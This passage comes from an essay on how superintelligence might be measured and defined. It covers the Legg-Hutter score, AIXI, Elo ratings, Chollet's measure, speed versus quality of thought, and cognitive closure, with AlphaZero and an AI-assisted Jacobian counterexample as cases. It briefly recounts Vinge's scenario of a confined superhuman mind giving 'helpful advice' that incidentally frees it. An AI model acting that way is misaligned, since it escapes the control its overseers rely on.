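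An agent's intelligence is then its total performance over all such environments, with simpler ones weighted more:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- Υ(π) is the Legg-Hutter score of the agent π.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is one of them.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the agent's value in that environment, meaning the total reward it can expect to collect there.
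- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights are there partly because E is infinite, so the environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reply that they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely. Any measure over infinitely many tasks needs unequal weights, but not necessarily these.

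The choice can decide who wins. Suppose there are just three environments, with complexities of one, two and three bits.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | |
| Agent A's value | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.525 |
| Agent B's value | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Agent A wins narrowly because of its performance in the simplest environment. Reversing the weights for the same two agents, so that the third environment counts for 0.5 and the first for 0.125, makes agent B win by 0.65 to 0.2625.

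Weights can shift like this because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The Legg-Hutter score uses the language of a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. A program that is short in one machine's language may be long in another's. This matters little for measuring complexity alone, because a fixed translation program can convert one language into the other, so complexities differ by no more than the translator's length. But the score puts complexity in an exponent, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

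### AIXI and the choice of machine

The agent with the highest possible score is *AIXI*, which Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it lowers the probability of the environments that don't fit it. It then calculates how much reward each possible course of action would bring on average across the environments that are still possible, and chooses the best one. AIXI won't get the top reward in every environment, but no agent has a higher weighted average.

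Nobody can build AIXI. To find an environment's complexity, a computer would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which ones. Even if the complexities were known, there would be far too many possible futures to work through. Genewein and colleagues therefore treat AIXI as the end of a continuum that real systems can only approach. They note that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that the score is also hard to turn into a practical test, because a computer can only approach its true value.

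AIXI also needs a reference machine to set its starting probabilities. If it uses the same machine as the score, it gets the highest score. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that with a different machine its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Their construction gives a high starting probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed rule, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. AIXI then follows the rule, however foolish, unless it expects very little reward from doing so, and therefore never learns that departing from the rule would have been harmless.

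The score is just as easy to rig. Suppose the first move in an environment alone determines the reward, which is the maximum for one move and nothing for the other. On a machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999, every agent that opens with the right move scores above 0.999, and the rest score below 0.001. Leike and Hutter show that for any rule a computer can follow, including "do nothing", some machine gives that rule a score very close to the maximum.

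These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that they should count as unnatural. But nobody knows how to define a natural machine. One attempt was to look for the machines that other machines simulate most easily, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine, but this leaves open which machine should be the standard.

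A mind that beat humans in every environment would score higher than them however the environments were weighted. Leike and Hutter proved that no such mind is possible if "every environment" means every computable one. Wherever two agents would act differently, someone can define an environment that rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's. In some environments, no agent can do better than one that does nothing. This is a good reason for definitions of superintelligence to say "virtually all domains of interest", as Bostrom's does, and not "all tasks".

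The score also doesn't give a sensible meaning to "twice as smart". Leike and Hutter consider it natural to choose weights so that an agent acting at random scores one half. With those weights, no agent, not even AIXI, could be twice as intelligent as one acting at random, because every score is below 1.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises another worry, which is that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex. But a simple environment can still be very hard. The rules of chess fit on a page, and no one has mastered the game. A transhuman mind could therefore still outscore humans on problems that are short to state, though nobody knows by how much. Legg and Hutter expected the chess computer Deep Blue to score very low, below even a crude program that keeps statistics on which actions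 have paid off. They would not guess the human score, and they wondered whether it was much higher than that of some learning algorithms.

### Head-to-head ratings

Chess players have a more practical scale, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. It predicts the result of a game from the difference between two players' ratings. If A has rating R<sub>A</sub> and B has rating R<sub>B</sub>, A's expected score is

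E<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Equal players each expect 0.5. If A is 800 points ahead, the exponent is −2, so A expects 1/1.01, or about 0.99. B would pick up about one point in a hundred games.

Elo ratings form an interval scale, at least where the formula fits the results. A lead of 120 points means that the stronger player scores about two points for every one the weaker player scores, whether they are novices or grandmasters. Adding 500 to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so the zero is arbitrary and a rating of 3,000 does not mean that a player is twice as good as one rated 1,500.

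Chess ratings, unlike IQ, can measure ability above that of the best human. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating, 2,882, in 2014. Enthusiasts who run chess programs against one another rate the strongest at about 3,600 or more. With a lead of 700 to 800 rating points, a program would be expected to score 98 or 99 points in 100 games against Carlsen at his peak.

But the two numbers come from separate pools, since humans earn their ratings against other humans and programs earn theirs almost entirely against other programs. Adding 200 points to every program's rating would not change the predictions for games between programs. Only games between humans and programs can put the two pools on a common scale, and serious ones have been rare since 2006, when Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2. Programs are undoubtedly far ahead of humans, but the size of the gap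 is uncertain.

Rating differences also shrink as players approach perfect play. Even a much smarter opponent can only draw against a player who never loses, so the two will get nearly equal ratings. Top chess programs may be close to this point, since they draw most of their games with each other unless testers start them from lopsided positions.

A single rating can also hide weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet lost to human amateurs. Elo gives each player a single number, so it can't represent a cycle in which the new program beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the new program.

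Researchers could in principle rate minds on many tasks in this way. Legg and Hutter discuss one such proposal, the Turing Ratio, and note that someone must still decide which tasks to include and how much weight to give each one. Indices that merge many benchmarks into one number, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, require the same decisions.

### How wide is the human range?

Good's guess about the baby Newton implied that the human range of intelligence is narrow. Games provide some evidence, because there are long records of how well humans and machines play them.

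Human chess players vary widely in skill. A new tournament player might have a rating of about 1,000, nearly 1,900 points below Carlsen's peak. Taken literally, the rating formula implies that the newcomer would score about one point in 50,000 games against him. By this measure, the gap between a novice and Carlsen is much larger than the gap between Carlsen and the best programs.

Machines took decades to cross that range. Mac Hack, the first program to enter human chess tournaments, played like a modest amateur in 1967. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 30 years later. Go took longer. Albert Zobrist wrote a program in 1968 that played at about the level of a complete beginner, and in 1998 a strong amateur could still give a leading program a 29-stone head start and win. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016.

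Go programs moved through the top of the human range much faster. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol five months later. By late 2017 a successor, AlphaGo Zero, had won all 100 games against the version that beat Lee (Silver et al., 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

These records count against the idea that a machine which reaches the bottom of the human range will soon pass the top. They are weaker evidence about how much human brains differ, which is what Good was talking about. Much of the difference between Carlsen and a novice comes from practice. The time a machine takes to cross the human range also depends on how much money and computing power people put in, and both rose sharply before AlphaGo. An exceptional brain could still differ only slightly in design from an average one, even if it performs much better.

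### Learning more from less

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argued against measuring skill itself, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a particular task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. For each task, his formula essentially divides the difficulty of generalising to new situations by the sum of the system's prior knowledge and its experience. It then weights the result by the skill reached and averages over a range of tasks.

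Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 100 units, and both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 90 units of experience and the other needs 990. Dividing difficulty by the sum of knowledge and experience gives the first a learning efficiency of 100/100, or 1, and the second 100/1,000, or 0.1. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in the three days before its 100–0 victory, far more than any human could play in a lifetime. It played much better than any human, but it probably learned less efficiently than good human players.

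This measure gives "ten times as intelligent" a meaning, since experience and prior knowledge both have a real zero. But Chollet defines his quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute them exactly. It is also unclear how much knowledge evolution has built into a human. In his practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the test-taker sees a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another and has to do the same with a new grid. The test controls for prior knowledge by relying only on basic notions such as objects and counting. The score is the percentage of puzzles solved, so it can't distinguish between two minds that solve them all.

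Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence ignores how efficiently an agent uses computing resources. They argue that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. Their measure still favors fast learning, since an agent that learns slowly misses out on reward. Their main disagreement with Chollet is over prior knowledge, which raises a mind's score on their measure but counts against it on his.

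### Margins over groups of experts

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, compares AI systems with teams of experts. The scale is named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by energy use. Chojecki scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes, such as planning, memory and generality, and combines the scores with a geometric mean, which gives a lower result than an ordinary average when ability is uneven. With equal weights, a system that scored 1 on nine axes and 0.1 on the tenth would get about 0.79, compared with 0.91 for an ordinary average. A zero on any axis makes the index zero.

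The index is little use far above the human level because each axis stops at 1. Chojecki suggests setting that point at the performance of an expert team or the ceiling of a hard test. He therefore adds a separate requirement for superintelligence, that the system beat the experts in every family of tasks by a standardised margin of, for example, 2. The margin is the average difference in quality divided by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain that average is.

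That makes the margin a measure of how confident we can be that a system beats the experts, more than of how far ahead it is. Suppose a system beats them by an average of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the difference varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 25 tasks the margin is 1 and the system fails, but with 100 tasks the margin is 2 and it passes. With 10,000 tasks the margin is 20, though the system is no better. Chojecki also requires a superintelligence to keep adding tools or revising itself, so a mind far ahead of every expert team would not qualify if it did neither.

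*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* tries to build ratio scales for tasks instead of minds. A task that makes no demand on a given ability is at level 0, and a task at level 6 is supposed to demand twice as much as one at level 3. A system's ability would be measured by how demanding a task it could handle. In principle such a scale has no top, but the first version stops at level 5 because people and language models find it hard to tell more than five levels apart with a single set of written criteria. Extending it far above the human level would be harder still, since someone would have to judge the demands of tasks that no human can do.

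### Which claims can the scales support?

The claim that a mind is smarter than every human requires only a ranking. Elo ratings can support it for a single game, and margins over experts can support it for a broad set of agreed tasks. The Legg-Hutter score could support it for untested minds, but only relative to a reference machine. IQ can support it only in the trivial sense that a machine got more answers right than anyone else on a test designed for people.

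Calling one mind *substantially* smarter than another requires a way to measure how far apart they are. Elo ratings do this for games by expressing the gap between players as odds of winning, and Chollet's measure would do it for learning if anyone could calculate it. Neither measures distance in general intelligence. No existing scale includes a mouse, a human and a superintelligence with meaningful gaps between them, so Chalmers's comparison with the mouse remains an analogy.

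We can't yet measure whether one mind is twice as smart as another, but we can sometimes compare how much human work each could do. Genewein and colleagues' threshold for superintelligence is in effect a number of person-years, which have a true zero, so ratios between them are meaningful. A mind that did 600,000 person-years of work in a year would be twice as productive as one that did 300,000. This measure doesn't cover problems that no amount of human work would solve.

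## Is a better mind something other than a faster mind or a larger group?

A mind that did two person-years of work in a year might only be thinking twice as fast as a person, or running as two copies. It might never have a thought that an ordinary person couldn't have. Most writers who expect transhuman minds expect more than extra speed or copies, but they have found it hard to say what else there would be.

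### The fast dog

Vinge came to this question in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) while arguing that people could not safely keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine themselves as prisoners whose masters thought a million times more slowly than they did. He thought the prisoners would come up with "helpful advice" within a few years of their own time that would incidentally set them free.

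Vinge called this kind of advantage *weak superhumanity*. The prisoners think faster than their masters but are no cleverer. *Strong superhumanity* would be more than a sped-up human-level mind, though he found it hard to say exactly what it would be like. As a thought experiment, he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life.

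Vinge asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would ever arrive at a human insight. Presumably it wouldn't. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first, so he evidently thought the dog's problem lay in how its mind was organised.

Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, posted to a transhumanist mailing list, drew the same distinction under the names *weak* and *strong superintelligence*. He was more cautious than Vinge. He accepted that no amount of speed would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human's, but reported only that "some people think" a human brain could fall short of a superintelligence in the same way. His caution is reasonable, since what is true of dogs may not be true of humans. He also warned that the distinction might not be at all clear-cut.

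A difference in the quality of minds can look like a difference in speed. Vinge wrote in his essay that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can work, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Someone who counted only problems solved per century would see a difference in speed, but the human advantage came from a new kind of mental operation, which is about as good an example of a difference in quality as anyone has.

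In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. As *Superintelligence 5* summarises them, a *speed superintelligence* can do what a human can do, but faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, without necessarily being faster or better at the things humans already do.

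Bostrom expected the forms of superintelligence to differ in their *direct reach*, the tasks each is suited to. But he thought they would have the same *indirect reach*, because any of them could eventually create the others. For example, a human-like mind that ran fast enough could spend subjective centuries on brain science and then build a mind better than its own. The fast dog could not do this, which suggests that humans may not be to a superintelligence what dogs are to humans.

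### How much speed buys

A mind running at a million times human speed would do a year of thinking in about 31.5 seconds. To that mind, a person who hesitated for two seconds before answering would seem to have been silent for 23 days. Vinge guessed that a weakly superhuman entity would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks at that speed would give it more than 57,000 years of thinking time.

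Bostrom thought electronic components could be ten million times faster than neurons. A mind built from such components would not necessarily think ten million times faster, since it might need many steps to do what a neuron does in one. Still, nothing known about computers rules out a very large speed-up.

Faster thinking doesn't shorten the waiting that most projects involve. Suppose a project takes ten years, of which the researchers spend nine thinking and one waiting for experiments to finish. If they think a thousand times faster, the nine years shrink to a little over three days, but the experiments still take a year, so the whole project goes only about 9.9 times faster. If they think a million times faster, the nine years shrink to less than five minutes, and the project still takes a year.

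The general rule is *Amdahl's law*, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If waiting takes up a fraction w of the original time, and everything else goes s times faster, the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

However large s becomes, S can never exceed 1/w.

| Share of the project spent waiting | Overall speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Limit at any speed of thought |
|---|---|---|
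| 0.1% | about 500 | 1,000 |
| 1% | about 91 | 100 |
| 10% | about 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | about 2 | 2 |

Proving theorems belongs near the top of the table and testing a drug on patients near the bottom. Genewein and colleagues point out that even purely digital AI researchers would have to wait for large experiments to run and for factories to make better chips.

Better thinking can shorten the wait for experimental results, because a researcher with better hypotheses needs fewer experiments to find the right one. If good choices cut the year of experiments to a fifth of a year, the project would go about 48 times faster than it originally did, which no increase in speed of thought alone could achieve. A mind that was only faster could get part of this benefit by spending some of its extra time planning. How much it gained would depend on whether its plans kept improving as it spent longer on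 them, and the dog's presumably wouldn't.

### Adding people

More minds can also do more thinking in a given time, though usually less efficiently. Ten people looking for a fact on the internet will find it only a little sooner than one person. A group has to split a task into parts that its members can do at the same time, and the members have to talk to each other. For these reasons, *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a single fast mind could do anything that a comparable group could. Groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches, but a fast mind could take different approaches one after another.

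In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues tested whether human groups have an intelligence of their own by giving 192 small groups a battery of tasks, such as brainstorming and solving visual puzzles. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, as individuals do on mental tests. A single *collective intelligence factor*, or *c*, accounted for about 43–44% of the variation in the groups' scores, according to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*. This factor correlated only weakly (0.15) with the members' average intelligence. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading other people's emotions and took roughly equal turns speaking.

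Later work has left the finding in dispute. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on separate tasks. By the usual calculation, *c* would account for about 7% of the variation in that performance. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect the correlations reliably. More worryingly, Woolley and her collaborators reproduced the factor every time they tried, while every attempt by independent researchers failed at least partly.

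A month later, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), an analysis of 22 studies and 1,356 groups, reported strong support for the factor. It also found that how a group collaborated predicted its collective intelligence better than its members' skill did. *High-performing teams* (2024) describes the structure of group intelligence as still debated.

Even if *c* is real, it doesn't show that a large group could be superintelligent. The experimenters mostly tested groups of two to six people for an hour or two, and ranking small groups against each other doesn't show how much a group gains from its thousandth member. The history of science might offer some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. One participant in the reading group for Bostrom's book estimated, from four lists of important advances, that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800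 to 2000. He blamed organisation, because scientists can't read or even notice most of each other's work. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One of them, who worked on graphene, said that once somebody had done the simple experiments in the field, each new one had to be harder than the last.

An estimate from an online discussion deserves little weight, but it matters which explanation is right. AI systems might avoid the organisational problems of human science, though they would still face increasingly difficult research questions.

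### What digital minds could do that human groups can't

Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power:

- They can take in and produce information at high speed. Present language models can read several books in seconds.
- More computing power can speed up their internal processing, either by making each step faster or by doing more steps at once.
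- Their working memory can be far larger than a human's, and they can memorise large parts of the internet.
- They can move from one computer to another, including to a better one.
- Their owners can copy them perfectly, along with everything they have learned, and can pause, restore or back up the copies.
- They can share experience directly. Identical copies can even exchange the numerical adjustments by which they learn, so that each copy learns from what happened to all of them.

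A hospital that wanted a thousand more surgeons as good as its best one would have to train them for over a decade, and most would turn out worse. If its best surgeon were a digital mind, the hospital would need only a thousand more computers to run copies of it. Communication would be easier too. Human organisations have layers of managers because a human chief executive can't talk to every employee, but an AI chief executive could.

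Copies of a mind share its blind spots, so if one copy has no idea how to attack a problem, a thousand copies may have no idea either. Genewein and colleagues argue that human groups gain both from working in parallel and from differences between specialists. They leave open how much a group of nearly identical AIs could gain from specialization, and say that present AI groups often gain only from working in parallel. Developers could presumably train some copies as specialists and then copy those. Sharing experience also has limits, because watching a recording of what another agent did is not always enough to learn how to make its decisions.

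Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher whom Genewein and colleagues discuss, has suggested that the first advantage on the list might have a drawback. Humans can take in and express very little information compared with what their brains process, and this limit may force them to form compact, abstract models of the world. A machine that can absorb everything may never need such models. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions, but it is unclear whether they could form equally good ones of their own.

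### Getting more out of each thought

Most of these advantages multiply the amount of thinking. Memory is different, because what a mind can hold at once affects which thoughts it can have. Suppose a discovery depends on noticing that three facts out of a million fit together. There are about 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> ways to choose three facts from a million. A person who wrote the facts on cards and considered one set of three per second would need about five billion years to go through them all.

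A good scientist makes discoveries by thinking of the right few facts, or at least a shortlist that contains them, rather than by trying every combination. A better scientist has a better shortlist. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that in AI, adding computing power to a brute-force search fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently, with better starting assumptions and rules of thumb.

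Quality of thought can be defined fairly plainly as how far a mind gets in a given number of steps. One example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. In matches that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, examined about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6. It clearly chose better positions to examine, judged them better, or both. It also did much more calculation on each position, so the comparison doesn't show that it needed only a thousandth of the computing power.

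In this sense a better mind differs from a faster one. A slower or cruder mind might still always be able to catch up, given enough time. A person with a box of cards could never spend five billion years on a task, but that is still a finite amount of time.

### Could some thoughts be closed to humans?

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that some ideas would remain impossible for a mind to understand even with unlimited time. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he called a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never let it understand that theory. A rat's mind is closed to much that a monkey can understand, and a monkey's mind is closed to much that a human can. Human minds also evolved, and McGinn saw no reason why they should be able to understand everything.

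McGinn's own example was consciousness. People learn only about their experiences when they look inward, and only about neurons when they examine brains. McGinn argued that neither method could lead humans to the property that connects experiences to the brain. He thought that this property existed and was perfectly natural, and that a different kind of mind might find it easy to understand.

The general idea is more persuasive than the example. Philosophers have long failed to explain consciousness, but we would expect this whether the explanation is beyond human understanding or merely difficult.

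The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that humans are *universal explainers*, able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. He argues by analogy with computers. Early calculating machines each did a few jobs, but once engineers had built a machine that could follow any program, no later machine could compute anything that it couldn't, given enough time and memory. Deutsch believes that human thought crossed a similar threshold. Other minds might be faster or remember more, he says, but humans can use computers to make up the difference. He regards the idea of a world forever beyond human explanation as no better than belief in the supernatural.

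One argument for this position is that a person with a pencil, enough paper and no deadline can carry out any algorithm. If a superintelligence is a computer program, a person could in principle work through it line by line and reach all the same conclusions.

A person doing one operation per second would need about three billion years to simulate a single second of a brain that performs 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. If someone did finish, they would have written down the superintelligence's thoughts, but it isn't obvious that they would have understood them. John Searle's *Chinese room* argument, from 1980, uses a similar case. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese questions. He still knows no Chinese, even though his answers may be perfect.

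Searle used the example to argue that running a program is never enough for understanding. Many philosophers reply that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, but both sides agree that the man doesn't. A human who simulated a superintelligence by hand would be in the same position, so the pencil-and-paper argument shows only that humans can produce any output a program can. Deutsch needs the further claim that humans can always turn such an output into an explanation they understand. He may be right about that, but the theory of computation doesn't prove it, and people can't load a new way of thinking into their heads the way an engineer loads a program onto a computer.

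The case for closure has a comparable weakness. It relies heavily on comparisons with animals, especially between humans and chimpanzees, whose brains have much the same structure as ours. But chimpanzees have no language. A human who fails to understand something can ask a question, read a textbook, follow written instructions, write down half an idea and return to it next year, or use a concept that someone else spent a lifetime developing. A chimpanzee can do none of this. Because the comparison crosses such an important threshold, it may reveal little about what would separate two minds that both have language.

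There might be further thresholds that we can't guess, just as an ape wondering about its own limits probably wouldn't have guessed that it lacked grammar.

Bostrom avoids the problem of language with another comparison, to people who lack a particular mental ability that most others have. A person with congenital amusia, for example, may have normal hearing and be highly intelligent, yet be unable to recognise a familiar tune. Extra time doesn't help much. If humans can lack an ability that other humans have, the whole species could lack abilities that no human has ever had, and nobody would notice. But a person with amusia can still identify the tune by learning to read a score, or by writing a program that recognises it from a recording, even though they can't hear it as other people do.

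This suggests that "closed to humans" covers several situations. Humans might be unable to *find* a truth themselves, to *check* it when a better mind showed it to them, or to *understand* why it was true. A mind that outdid humans only at finding truths would be a superb colleague. If humans also couldn't check or understand its results, they would have to take its word for them. Chess and mathematics now provide some evidence about all three abilities.

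### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

AlphaZero learned much of what humans know about chess without ever seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) reports many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human concepts. The match may not be complete. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different program of grandmaster strength. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy from its deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. Humans might still be able to learn a concept that doesn't match any of their own.

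In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this directly. AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into thousands of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in those numbers that were consistently stronger along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along lines it had considered and rejected, and treated each one as a candidate concept.

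They then discarded candidates that were not teachable or not new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human grandmasters' games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

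Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then studied three or four concepts each. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, but with no explanation and no label for the concept. Finally they tried new puzzles illustrating the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

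| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Solved afterwards (new puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a more advanced square, where Black could drive it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is normally a bad exchange. Here White comes out ahead because the pawn has moved, and would be lost if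 it hadn't.

Chess players have long known how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, but the way AlphaZero combined such ideas surprised the grandmasters. One called a plan useful but "not natural". Schut and colleagues conjecture that human players learn strong associations between ideas and positions, and that AlphaZero's associations are different. If so, the grandmasters already knew most of the ideas but rarely combined them in these ways.

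The experiment is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The grandmasters might have improved partly because the first set of solutions prompted them to look for stranger moves in general. The researchers think top players are less prone to this than weaker ones, but they could have tested for it with a control group of grandmasters who studied ordinary AlphaZero positions. They did make that comparison with the student program, which learned more from the concept positions than from random ones.

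The result is one-sided evidence about closure. It shows that a program far stronger than any human had at least a few ideas that humans had missed and could learn from a handful of examples. But the researchers deliberately selected ideas that a weaker player could learn, so their teachability test might have excluded an idea that no human could ever learn. Such an idea might also be among the five concepts on which nobody improved, but with four test puzzles or fewer per concept, chance could easily explain the lack of improvement.

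### The Jacobian conjecture

A sharper example comes from mathematics, where a proof or counterexample can settle a question for good. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps that turn several complex numbers into the same number of new ones using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Some of these maps give different outputs for any two different inputs that are close enough together. The conjecture was that such a map also gives different outputs for inputs that are far apart, and that it can always be reversed using only the same three operations.

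On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had found a counterexample with the company's Fable 5 model (Monash Lens, *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, 2026). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement also credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. Computer-checked proofs that the counterexample works appeared the same day.

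The map takes three numbers x, y and z and returns these three:

- (1 + xy)<sup>3</sup>z + y<sup>2</sup>(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)<sup>2</sup>z + 3xy<sup>2</sup>(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x<sup>2</sup>y − x<sup>3</sup>z

School algebra is enough to check half of the claim. The different inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The other half, that the map never merges nearby points, holds if the Jacobian determinant, which describes how the map stretches space around each point, is never zero. A short calculation shows that it equals −2 everywhere.

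Finding the map was harder, and the mathematician Terence Tao explained why on his blog the next day, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). For a map of this complexity, the determinant could have 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to cancel. A typical polynomial of this degree in three variables has 120 coefficients to adjust, so three of them have only 360. Tao concluded that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a map.

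Within a day, mathematicians also had an explanation, which Tao set out to retell with as few "miracles" as possible. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic splits into three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear expression, so three different starting points lead to the same cubic. But if the original expressions change only slightly, we can still tell which factor was which. Multiplication therefore merges distant points without merging nearby ones, as a counterexample must. The problem then has to be cut down to three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that this can be done, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why it works. He used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations.

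Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen took a different approach in *Jacobian Conjecture*, using a few simple properties to derive which combinations of x, y and z appear in the map. They did not explain the coefficients, but Tao's construction produces the whole map, coefficients included, up to a trivial change of variables.

Mathematicians failed to find this counterexample for 87 years, then checked it in minutes and largely understood it within a day. Their long failure would have been poor evidence that the answer was beyond human understanding. We should therefore be slower to conclude that consciousness is beyond human understanding just because the problem has been equally stubborn, though mathematicians at least knew what a counterexample would look like, and nobody knows what McGinn's missing property would look like.

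The counterexample is less useful for separating quality from speed. Fable may have searched more cleverly than any human had. It may also have tried many more approaches than a human would have had the patience for, drawn on a wider knowledge of the literature, or started in the right place by luck. The finished result doesn't show which of these mattered, and Alpöge's and Mathew's part in the work makes it even harder to tell.

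A better test would give a human and a machine more and more time on the same problems and see whether the human catches up. If human performance kept rising towards the machine's, speed would explain the gap, but if it levelled off well below, the machine would have an advantage in quality, at least for any length of time that humans could spend. Nobody has run such a test on difficult research problems, where it might take decades.

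Cases like these can't settle whether some thoughts are closed to humans, because people publish and celebrate the results they can check and soon understand. One sign of a closed thought would be a machine that kept making correct predictions in some field while the best human specialists, after years of studying its full explanation, still couldn't work out what it would predict next. Even then, they might wonder whether the subject was beyond them or the machine was just bad at explaining it.

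## Would repeated improvement lead to such a mind?

Good thought it would, and he made the case in a single paragraph. Its steps are roughly these:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than humans can.
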